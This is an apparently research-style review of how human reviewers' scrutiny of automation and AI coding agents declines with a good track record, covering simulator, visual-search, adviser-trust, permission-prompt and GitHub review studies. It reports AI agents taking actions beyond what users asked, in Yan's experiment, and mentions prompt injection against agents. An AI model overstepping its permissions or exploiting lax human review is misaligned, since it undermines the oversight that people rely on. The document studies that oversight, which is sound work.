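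In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built such findings into a general account of complacency as a way of dividing attention among competing tasks. A manual task suffers visibly as soon as a person neglects it, while an automated one usually keeps running, so attention moves to the manual task. This can happen even while the person is looking at the automated task. In some of the eye-tracking research they discuss, people looked directly at the information that would have revealed a failure and still missed it.

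The review found complacency among experienced pilots and air traffic controllers as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not eliminate it. This makes sense because practicing with a reliable machine mostly gives people more evidence that it works. Letting trainees experience failures helped more than only warning them that failures could happen, but it did not fully solve the problem.

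Parasuraman and Manzey also describe how complacency could reinforce itself. When a person skips a check and nothing goes wrong, the saved effort encourages them to skip the next one. They compare this to "learned carelessness". A failure with obvious consequences interrupts the process. Trust drops, often sharply the first time, then recovers as the machine works again. People are therefore least prepared for the first failure. Experiments in which the machine fails every few minutes can understate the problem, because most of the failures they measure come after the first.

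### Missing rare targets while looking for them

People in the flight simulator mostly missed failures because their attention was elsewhere. People also miss things they are actively searching for, and they miss a larger share when there are few to find. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported this low-prevalence effect in 2005, using displays somewhat like the X-ray images that airport screeners inspect. According to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), observers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

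These observers had no machine helping them, so misplaced trust in a machine cannot explain the result. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes two changes in how people search when targets are rare. They give up sooner when they have found nothing, and they demand stronger evidence before they report a target. The second change can be rational, because an ambiguous shape in a bag is less likely to be a knife when very few bags contain one.

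The earlier calculations of when reading a change is worthwhile assumed that *d*, the chance that an inspection catches an existing fault, stays constant as the agent's failure rate falls. If this effect lowers *d* too, reading a change prevents less expected loss than the developer supposes, and finding nothing is weaker evidence that the change is sound. She might read every line of the agent's three-hundredth change and still be less likely to spot a wrong tax rate than she was in the first week.

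When targets become rarer, people can miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. The ten who could not change an answer missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when 2% did. In a thousand displays, that is about 50 missed tools in the first case and about six in the second. Similarly, when an agent improves, fewer defects can get past its reviewer even if the reviewer has become much worse at finding them.

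The other ten people could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Before these corrections, their miss rate rose from 8% to 27% as tools became rare. After them, it rose only from 4% to 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that the observers had often seen the tool but had answered "absent" too quickly to stop themselves, which would make the misses partly motor errors. However, an experiment with ten people could easily fail to detect a smaller effect on perception.

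Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their finding about hasty responses applied to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and examine fewer than a hundred images a day. They cited a 2003 study in which the rarity of disease had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. Later evidence suggests that rarity does affect experts. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which expert readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common. Clinical work differs from a test session in other ways, including interruptions and the consequences of a false alarm, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that the low-prevalence effect isn't limited to students who respond too quickly.

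Some kinds of fault are also much rarer than faults in general. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, give the example of mammography, in which about 0.5% of cases involve cancer but fewer than 0.05% show one particular warning sign, a distortion in the structure of the breast. Using data from millions of searches, they find that people are especially prone to miss extremely rare items. A developer may similarly see a fault of some kind in the agent's work every month but a time-zone error only once in two years.

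In three experiments with a total of 125 adults, *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. People had to pick an item on every display, even when there was no target, and the low-prevalence effect shrank greatly. A code reviewer could try naming the line most likely to be wrong in every change before approving it, though faults in code are less likely than knives to resemble one another.

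### When a missed failure is not complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that experimenters had been too quick to infer complacency from missed failures. People cannot watch several things continuously, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some events. In the flight simulator, a fault stayed visible for ten seconds. A participant who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds and never misread them would have caught only a third of the failures. Whether that was often enough depends on how much attention each glance took from other tasks and how much a missed failure mattered.

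Moray argued in 2003 that a complacent person checks less often than the best available strategy requires, and a sceptical person checks more often. A researcher who calls someone complacent therefore has to state what the best strategy is and show that the person checked less often than it requires, because even a very low detection rate does not establish complacency by itself.

Moray and Inagaki also objected on moral grounds to calling operators complacent. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, a 2018 article on accident investigation, they write that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". They add that the real fault may lie in the design of the system. Investigators still use the label. Aerossurance reports that when Britain's rail accident investigators reviewed accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005, they classed 75%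 as involving "complacency and over familiarity". In one near miss in 2015, a team had walked back safely from a work site while trains were running and assumed that they could do it again after lunch. One safe walk is very little evidence that the next will be safe, so there is a reason to criticize the team's assumption besides the near miss itself.

The 1993 experiment offers some evidence of undersampling, even without a formal standard. If the participants with a constant routine had neglected the gauges to focus on tracking or fuel management, they should have done better at those tasks than the other participants, but according to the 1992 account they did not. The participants with a varying routine caught far more failures without doing measurably worse on their other tasks. The groups were small, so a modest decline could have been missed, and people may have valued the chance to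 relax, which nobody measured.

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modeled the penalty for each way of dividing attention among the simulator's tasks and identified the strategy with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This result can follow from reasonable assumptions about the penalties, though it seems to contradict the inspection threshold, under which a more reliable machine should be checked less.

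A calculation simpler than a full model of the three tasks shows how the failure rate affects whether glancing at the gauges is worthwhile, assuming each glance does a little harm to tracking. If two failures occur in ten minutes and each is visible for ten seconds, a failure is visible for 20 of the 600 seconds, so one glance in 30 finds one. Glancing is then worthwhile if missing a failure does more harm than 30 glances. With seven failures in ten minutes, about one glance in nine finds one, so the threshold drops to about nine glances. In both cases, a glance every ten seconds catches every failure, and more frequent glances add nothing.

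If missing one failure is as bad as having to make 100 glances, the participant should look every ten seconds whether the routine's reliability is 87.5% or 56%. If it is only as bad as five glances, the participant should ignore both routines. Reliability changes the best strategy only if a missed failure is as bad as about nine to 30 glances. In that range, the participant should watch the less reliable routine and ignore the more reliable one. Reliability would also make no difference to the best strategy if every gauge fault the participant failed to see counted as a miss, including those the routine repaired, because each block had 16 faults at either level of reliability.

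Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to eye-tracking data from the later repetition of the experiment. The participants with the constant 87.5% routine divided their attention less efficiently than the others. The intervals between their glances at the gauges grew longer for the first half hour, then shrank towards those of the other participants, although the routine was working as before. Because their monitoring became more efficient over time, Bagheri and Jamieson conclude that complacency does not explain their poor performance.

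That conclusion goes somewhat too far. If complacency means checking less than a justified standard requires, these participants may have been complacent at first and become less so. But the eye-tracking data are evidence against the idea that a machine's continued success makes people watch it less and less. Detection rates did not reflect the recovery in attention, so they are a poor substitute for measuring it.

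Trust did not account for the differences between groups either. Participants' ratings of the routine were about the same at every level of reliability, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Individual participants who trusted the routine more, however, tended to look at the gauges less often and catch fewer failures. People with the constant 87.5% routine tended to have the least confidence in their own monitoring. They knew the routine could fail and saw few failures, so they may have suspected they were missing some.

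### From gauges to pull requests

The effect of competing work is probably the laboratory finding that applies best to code review. Developers review agents' changes between writing their own code, answering messages and starting the agent on its next task. If the simulator results apply, an agent's good record will reduce scrutiny much more when the developer is busy than when they have little else to do. Overload would then make changes harder to review and also strengthen the effect of past successes. Researchers could miss this interaction if they treat workload and complacency as rival explanations.

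The simulator result that a machine's reliability should not affect how often people check it does not apply to code review. In the simulator, one glance checked all four gauges for faults, and a fault disappeared if nobody looked in time. A pull request stays available until someone reviews it, and reading it can catch faults only in that change, so the inspection threshold applies directly. A developer who reads less as the agent improves may therefore be following the best strategy.

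People can review carelessly even when they set their own pace. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers could look at each display for as long as they liked, and the experimenters warned them against answering "absent" automatically. They still answered faster before the rare targets they missed than before those they found. Mistaken keypresses or clicks should matter less in code review than they did in the experiment, because a reviewer who notices a fault just after clicking "approve" can often withdraw the approval. They could matter more for permission prompts, where one keystroke can start an irreversible action.

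Text also makes scrutiny harder to observe. Anyone who looks at a gauge can see that its pointer is out of range, so glances are a reasonable measure of how well a participant is monitoring it. But a line of code that applies last year's tax rate looks much like one that applies this year's. To catch the error, a developer has to understand what the line should do, and neither her reading time nor her eye movements show whether she does. The simulator experiments are therefore better evidence about whether people will look than about whether they will find errors when they do.

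The simulator erased missed faults after ten seconds without reporting them, but it did so for only two hours. A developer can go for months without learning of a fault she approved, which gives her much longer to conclude that close reading is unnecessary. However, faulty code stays faulty, whereas the simulator's gauges reset themselves, so she can still discover the fault later. A customer may eventually complain about an invoice, and the developer can then trace the fault to the change she approved and correct her view of the agent.

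The experiments also used machines that failed far more often than a good coding agent should. With the 87.5% routine, participants who missed two-thirds of the failures let through about one gauge fault in 12. If an agent leaves a fault in one change out of 200, a reviewer who also misses two-thirds of the faults lets through far fewer, one for every 300 changes.

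## Experiments on rare failures, feedback and repeated approvals

A fault that appears in one change out of 200 is hard to learn about from experience. Suppose many developers have each reviewed 300 changes from the same agent and noticed every fault. About 22% would have seen no faults, and about 19% would have seen three or more. Psychologists have studied how such differences in luck affect what people do next, mostly in experiments with gambles.

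### Rare outcomes learned from experience

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared two ways of learning about a risk. One hundred students at the Technion in Israel chose between pairs of gambles for small sums of money. Half of them read the odds. The other half could press two buttons, each of which drew an outcome from one of the gambles, as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for real.

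One of the six problems resembles the developer's choice between reading a change and merging it unread. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from experience by pressing the buttons. In all six problems, this second group chose as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than the other students did, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

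Small samples explain much of this. The median student pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. Probability theory predicts such shortfalls. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss, about 392 will see the loss once or never, although the average is two. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

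Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that the gap between the two groups came from sampling error, and that someone who has never seen the large loss isn't necessarily reasoning badly when she takes the gamble. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error explains. Hertwig and colleagues' own data included some evidence for this. The average payoff in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%, even though the gambles never changed and the later draws were therefore no more informative.

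A developer who has reviewed 300 changes has a much larger sample than these students, but favouring recent results could still mislead her. If an agent leaves a fault in one in 200 changes, there is a 90% chance that the last 20 contain none. Giving old results somewhat less weight is sensible when vendors keep updating the agent, but it means that a rare failure soon drops out of the evidence she uses.

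Reading the odds might correct for this. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child out of 14,000. Parents can read that figure. Doctors know it too but have rarely seen a case, so they may weigh the risk differently from parents. If a company published its agent's measured fault rate, developers could likewise consider that figure alongside their own experience.

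A record of past results can also change behaviour even when it doesn't help predict future results. In several experiments in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, people predicted coin tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. The reward doubled with each additional correct prediction they bet on, from 25 cents for none to $8 for all five. Betting on three pays best on average, regardless of how the earlier tosses went, but people who had been lucky made riskier bets. A coding agent's record does contain information about the agent, but some of the confidence a developer draws from it may be similarly unjustified.

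### Near misses counted as successes

Suppose the billing developer's agent tries to run a clean-up script on the live database, and the script fails because a password expired that morning. When she estimates how often the agent goes wrong, she should count this as a failure, since the script would have deleted the invoices if the password had still worked.

People often count near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated managers with near misses about as highly as successful managers, and rated both significantly higher than managers who failed. In later experiments, people who had information about near misses chose riskier options than people who did not.

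Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure, even though a mission's survival is some evidence for a lower estimate. If their estimates stayed the same, neither the probability of a fault nor its cost has changed in the inspection inequality, so the extra risk is hard to justify. Likewise, a developer could check her agent's work less while still reporting in a survey that it fails as often as ever.

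How people interpret a near miss seems to matter. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people underestimate danger when they see near misses as disasters that did not occur. Managers may be able to influence this interpretation. Design World, an engineering magazine, describes a study of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010, in which NASA recognised near misses better when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. However, leaders may emphasise safety when everyone is already more alert, such as after an accident.

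### Advisers with good and bad records

Those experiments did not involve AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an AI adviser's track record mattered by giving people advisers with different records. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, one at a time, and answered each again.

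The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer every time, a mixed one half the time and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers. In some conditions, participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

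| Experiment and adviser | Participants learned the right answers? | Switched after a helpful record | Switched after a mixed record | Switched after an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, 106 students | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI, 97 students | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI, 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
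| 4: human, 123 adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

The third experiment is the most informative about feedback because it randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. Its last question was also the hardest test of the adviser, which argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt about 95% sure of. With feedback, students who had seen the adviser give four good answers were about three times as likely to give up their correct answer as students who had seen it give four bad ones. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference.

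This result supports the earlier concern about censored feedback, but the students without feedback did notice some of the errors. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, they switched answers 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet resisting several false arguments did not make them warier of the adviser on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

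A developer may behave the same way if she sends back a change that looks wrong and then reads the next one no more closely. Unlike the students, she can get feedback by running the code, and a failing test may settle in seconds whether the change was wrong. Her position is closer to theirs when she and the agent disagree about something that no test covers, such as which tax rule applies to a foreign customer.

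Participants' reliance on an adviser also did not always match their opinion of it. In the first experiment, students rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still adopted its last answer. They were unsure of their own answers to that question, so even a poor adviser may have seemed better than guessing. An adviser they knew was always wrong would have been useful, because they could have chosen the opposite of its recommendation.

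#### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues found that trust in AI advisers was high from the start and fell when participants learned of errors. They had more or less expected trust to start low and grow with success, as it might for developers using an agent. In the fourth experiment, when an AI adviser and a participant disagreed in their first conversation, the adviser changed the participant's mind 83% of the time. After four correct answers, the figure was 90%, which was not a statistically significant increase. In the first experiment, the mixed adviser's success rate fell from 77% to 54% over the first four conversations.

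A good record still seems to have helped somewhat. The 83% figure is a misleading baseline because the advisers argued for the truth more often in those first conversations than in the last one. When Jones and colleagues used a baseline with the same balance of true and false claims as the last conversation, success rose from 74% to 90%. This comparison was exploratory, and another version of it gave a weaker result.

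The high starting point may still reflect earned trust in AI, because many participants had probably used other chatbots, though never this adviser. In the fourth experiment, 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised it as one, although the instructions called it only "an advisor". Four successes should barely change a well-established opinion. If someone's initial opinion is equivalent to having seen ten failures in 100 attempts, four correct answers lower her estimate of the failure rate only from 10% to 9.6%.

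For coding agents, this means that past success could explain low scrutiny in the first week of use as well as in the seventh month. A developer may trust a new agent from the start because an older one worked well for her. Researchers who measure only how her scrutiny changes after she adopts the new agent would then miss much of the effect of past success.

The fourth experiment also compared AI advisers with human ones. A helpful record raised the AI's success by 35 percentage points over a mixed record. It raised the human advisers' success by only six points, an increase that could be due to chance. People may expect a machine to behave more consistently and therefore treat its past as a better guide. But the researchers had told the human advisers, who were other participants, to argue for assigned answers, and many explained even correct answers badly. The result may therefore be weak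 evidence about the record of a colleague who knows the code.

All these percentages measure persuasion, which depends on the quality of the arguments as well as on trust. In the third experiment, some students got only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer. That message changed 17% of final answers, while conversations changed 42%. An agent's pull request usually also comes with a fluent summary, which may convince a developer to approve the change regardless of the agent's record.

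The experiments were also brief and had low stakes. In the first, conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and in three of the four experiments they were all students. An adviser that is wrong four times out of four is far less reliable than any agent a developer would keep using. The results are good evidence that people need to learn of errors before they lose trust, but much weaker evidence about what happens after an agent has succeeded 300 times.

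### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic tested how people respond to a long series of permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed.

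Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped six of the 116 it missed, so requiring human approval as well as the check would have caught about one in 20 of the dangerous commands that the check let through.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is the kind of decline that a record of harmless prompts would produce. But the decline accounts for only roughly 36 of the 910 misses, since testers who kept refusing at the early rate would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. Some testers may have become careless within the first few prompts, so the record of harmless prompts could explain a larger share. Even so, most testers paid little attention from early on, like the participants who trusted an unfamiliar AI adviser.

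#### How far the result can be trusted

Anthropic published the experiment to support its decision to make the automated check the default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. Willison, writing the next day, readily accepted that constant approval requests do not make people safe, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in content the agent reads. Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands the testers and the check each stopped, but not how many harmless ones. Both figures are needed because a system that refused every command would stop all the dangerous ones.

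The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they would lose nothing if a command deleted a database. By the inspection inequality, they therefore had little reason to read the prompts. The billing developer would have much more to lose. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual. Which effect was stronger is hard to judge, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers stop dangerous commands in their own work.

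The decline within a session may have occurred because testers got tired or began to approve prompts by habit. They may also have learned that dangerous prompts were rare, since after 50 harmless ones a person who began with no expectations should put the chance that the next is dangerous at about 2%. The low-prevalence effect could have contributed too, because each session contained only one dangerous command. Anthropic also does not report whether it placed that command at random. If it did not, the testers who had answered more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

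Fatigue is the hardest of these to separate from trust, because both grow with every prompt in a session. A night's rest should make a tired tester more careful again, but not one who had learned that the prompts were safe. A single session therefore cannot distinguish the two, and it is a poor model of the trust a developer builds over seven months.

#### Fewer prompts, but no better protection

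Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that showing people fewer approval prompts did not make them more careful, which suggests that repetition alone does not explain carelessness. In the experiment, 113 people with no professional software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

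One group approved or rejected every action. Another first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing whether the agent could always take them, could never take them or had to ask. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Yan notes that the two designs differed in several ways, so the number of prompts may not explain the gap. For instance, setting rules could have made people feel already protected.

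Yan's figures imply that the people who judged every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's participants had just practised on examples of each kind of action, and the prompts described the actions in plain language. Bad actions were also common, at seven out of 18. The difference suggests that people can use permission prompts fairly well when they have a reason to expect trouble and can understand what they are approving. A developer whose agent almost never oversteps has no such reason to expect trouble.

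### An author's reputation without a record

A track record affects a reviewer partly by giving the author a reputation. *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reputation alone changes how people inspect code. In the study, 37 students, most of them postgraduates, reviewed six patches to a large open-source charting program while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers attributed patches either to "J. Miller", a senior developer paid $100 an hour, or to "M. Smith", a developer paid $40 an hour. The same patch carried different labels for different students.

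Labelling a patch's author as senior or junior made little difference to how long students spent on it or how they judged it. They spent an average of 429 seconds on patches with the senior label and 420 seconds on those with the junior label. They accepted 54% of the senior patches and 57% of the junior ones, and judged about two-thirds correctly in both cases. They did look somewhat more at the relevant sections of code when the label said "senior", which is the opposite of what one would expect if reputation made people skim.

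The patch's priority label did change their effort. Students spent 449 seconds on patches marked high priority and 406 seconds on those marked low priority, although 68% said that urgency did not affect their decisions. Under the inspection model, reviewers should read more closely when a problem matters more. However, the difference was only just statistically significant, and the researchers made many comparisons.

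These results make it less likely that a respected name alone reduces scrutiny, but they do not rule it out. Review times varied so much that an effect of half a minute could have gone undetected. The students also had up to ten minutes for each patch and no other tasks to do. In the flight simulator experiments, people neglected a reliable machine only when other tasks competed for their attention, so a reputation might reduce scrutiny in a busy office even if it has no effect in a quiet laboratory.

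A job title is also much weaker evidence than a track record. The students had never seen J. Miller's code work or fail, while the billing developer has seen several hundred of her agent's changes. The experiment is therefore closer to reading the odds than to learning them from experience, and Hertwig and colleagues found that people can make opposite choices in those two situations.

Reviewers say they treat the reputations of people and AI systems differently. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked them how they check complicated logic in pull requests. 52.6% said they would trust a human author's reasoning, while 15.0% said they would trust an AI system's output if the tests passed. These are slightly different shortcuts, and both figures are self-reports. Jones and colleagues, who measured behaviour, found that an AI adviser benefited more from a good record than a human did.

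### What a direct test would need

Of these experiments on AI systems and code, only Jones and colleagues' varied the track record itself. Anthropic's testers saw more or fewer harmless prompts before the dangerous one, so fatigue rose with the length of the record. Yabesi and colleagues changed the author's name and job title, and Yan changed the way people gave permission.

The closest experiment with a coding agent varied the quality of the agent's current work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code that passed the available checks despite a defect. Participants readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others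 saw evidence of it but misread it.

In interviews before the experiment, the researchers asked 12 regular users of AI when they stopped evaluating its work. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became more careful after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. The interviews did not show whether such renewed care lasts. The experiment also cannot show how a long run of successes would have affected participants' scrutiny, because each participant saw all three kinds of output within a few tasks.

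A direct test would randomly assign developers to see different track records from equally good agents. One group might see no faults in its first 100 changes and another might see five. Both groups would then review identical changes. Because the code and workload would be the same, any difference in how they reviewed those changes would have to come from the track record. The researchers would also need to tell some developers about every fault they missed and leave others to find out for themselves.

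To measure what reviewers miss, the researchers would have to plant faults and remove them before release. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends such planted items, which it calls canaries, and suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time. Each canary a developer finds changes the track record under study, so the researchers would have to use few and place most near the end. They would also need to measure effort, for example through the tests a developer runs and the files she opens. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that there is still no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions.

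Further variations could separate trust from other causes of less careful review. Researchers could give developers a few days' rest, which should reverse fatigue. To tell whether developers have updated their view of the agent or are approving its work out of habit, the researchers could include both payment code and internal reports. They could also tell some developers that a new agent has replaced the old one while giving them the same code. All the developers should have other ordinary work competing for their attention.

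The trial would also have to be large. The researchers would need about 385 planted faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of faults caught. At three faults per developer, that means roughly 130 developers per group, or more if the same people tend to miss all three. A large software company could run such a trial within its normal review process, but few university laboratories could recruit that many professional developers for several weeks.

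## Pull request histories: the same reviewers over time

GitHub already has a public record of who reviewed which pull request, when, and with what verdict. Researchers can use it to follow the same developers for months as they do real work, whereas a trial with randomly assigned track records would be expensive. But they cannot control what those developers see, so any change is much harder to explain than to detect.

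In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu and colleagues used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents submitted to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Between January and July 2025, 2,494 people left 16,895 reviews on these pull requests. The researchers selected the 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of them. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews, about two-thirds of the total. The median reviewer wrote 17, and 52 people wrote at least 50.

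### How approvals changed

Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and split them at the midpoint. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half to 36.8% in the second. Averaging over people instead of reviews gives almost the same result, so a few very busy reviewers do not account for the increase. The rise is also too consistent to be due to chance.

For a more detailed picture, the researchers divided each history into ten stretches and pooled everyone's first tenth, everyone's second tenth and so on.

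| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Reviews that only comment | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose 6.7 points from the first half of the history to the second, and 14.5 points from the first tenth to the last. Both figures measure the same trend, but the second is larger because it compares the two ends of the history.

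The study counts reviews, and one pull request can receive several. More than half of all reviews neither approved the change nor formally requested another version. Suppose the billing developer comments on one change twice before approving it, but comments on the next only once before approving it. Her approval rate rises from 33% (one of three reviews) to 50% (one of two), although she approved both changes. Part of the measured rise could therefore reflect fewer rounds of correction per change.

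Over the whole period, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. These figures don't reliably show which individuals changed. A reviewer with 17 reviews and a constant one-in-three chance of approving would typically see her rate differ by about 23 percentage points between halves by chance, and the actual spread across reviewers was 25 points. The study is good evidence of a small average shift, but it cannot show which reviewers became careless, if any did.

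The timing of the rise does not fit the simplest Bayesian model, in which most of the learning comes early. In this study, approvals stayed between 27% and 30% for the first four tenths and rose mostly after that. Improving agents, lengthening queues or growing habit could each produce a late rise, and so could learning, if reviewers needed a certain amount of evidence before they changed their behavior.

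These agents also lacked the nearly spotless record that makes the billing developer's position difficult. In the first tenth, reviewers asked for changes in one in nine reviews. The study therefore shows how people responded to the agents of early 2025, which often needed correction. It is weaker evidence about agents that fail once in 200 changes.

### Time, size, agents and human authors

Approvals could have risen because everyone was approving more by July than in January, regardless of experience. To check, Yu and colleagues fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from both the date and the number of reviews that person had already done. More experience predicted a higher chance of approval for 65% of reviewers, while a later date did so for only 46%, and the average effect of the date was close to zero.

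This is some evidence against a steady improvement in agents that every reviewer would have noticed at the same time. However, each reviewer's experience grows as time passes, and 17 reviews give little information for separating the effects of experience and date. Some improvements would also depend on experience rather than the date. A team that has used an agent for three months may have learned to write better instructions and to assign it jobs it does well. The agent's changes would then deserve more approvals even if the vendor had not changed the agent.

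The researchers also found that the monthly median size of the agents' pull requests stayed nearly the same, so smaller changes do not explain the rise. Easier changes still might, because 200 lines of routine tests are much simpler to judge than 200 lines that change how a program handles payments.

Results for individual agents are less certain. Among people who had reviewed the same agent at least five times, the approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub Copilot, 3.8 points for Cognition AI's Devin and 1.8 points for OpenAI's Codex, and fell by 1.4 points for the Cursor agent. Only the Copilot result is clearly distinguishable from no change. Copilot also had the most reviewers, with 241 compared with 95 for Devin and far fewer for the other two.

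Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approvals rose by 8.7 to 9.8 points for Codex, Copilot and Devin. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers changed, since it would be a coincidence if three agents improved by about the same amount. But the comparison covers only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and the vendors updated all of the agents during 2025. Approvals fell by 10.3 points in the ten pairs involving Cursor, which mostly shows how noisy such small groups are.

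Yu and colleagues' most useful control was a set of 11,415 reviews of 6,618 pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' work less often than people's (30.7% compared with 37.8%). By June, they approved agents' work about ten percentage points more often, and the rate for people's work had fallen to 29.1%. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, both rates should have risen.

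So the change seems specific to agents' pull requests, but two other explanations would also fit. Agents may have improved while people did not. Developers may also have begun giving agents the straightforward jobs and keeping the awkward ones, which would raise the agents' rate and lower the people's even if no reviewer changed standards. The comparison also uses monthly averages, because too few people had enough reviews of both kinds for the researchers to compare how each person treated agents and colleagues.

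*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), a study of code quality, covers much the same data and months. Kraishan compared 37,623 pull requests from five agents with a matched set from people and found that the agents' code had 37% lower odds of containing a security smell, a pattern such as a password written into the code. Reviewers who approved agents' work more readily than people's were therefore not obviously wrong to do so. But security smells are only one kind of fault, and a comparison with people does not show whether the agents' code improved from January to July.

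### Whether fewer comments point to habit

As approvals rose, inline comments fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues base their argument for habit mainly on this drop. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have approved more changes but inspected each one as closely as before. Because comments fell, they conclude that reviewers cut their effort by more than the evidence justified.

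Under the inspection inequality, however, a reviewer who learns that faults are rarer should read less. If approvals rose while inspection stayed the same, that would suggest that the code had improved and reviewers had not adjusted. A drop in comments is therefore consistent with rational updating as well as with habit.

The fall in comments may also add little information beyond the rise in approvals. Reviewers usually comment when they want something changed, so approving reviews have fewer comments. If approving reviews had no inline comments and other reviews averaged 1.4 throughout, the rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% would lower the overall average from 1.01 comments per review to 0.81, close to the observed 0.79. If approving reviews averaged 0.3 comments, the rise in approvals would still account for about two-thirds of the fall.

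The same mechanism would explain why the two trends occur in the same reviewers. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review than before, while those whose rate barely changed wrote slightly more. If reviewers had become less careful regardless of their verdict, the second group should also have commented less.

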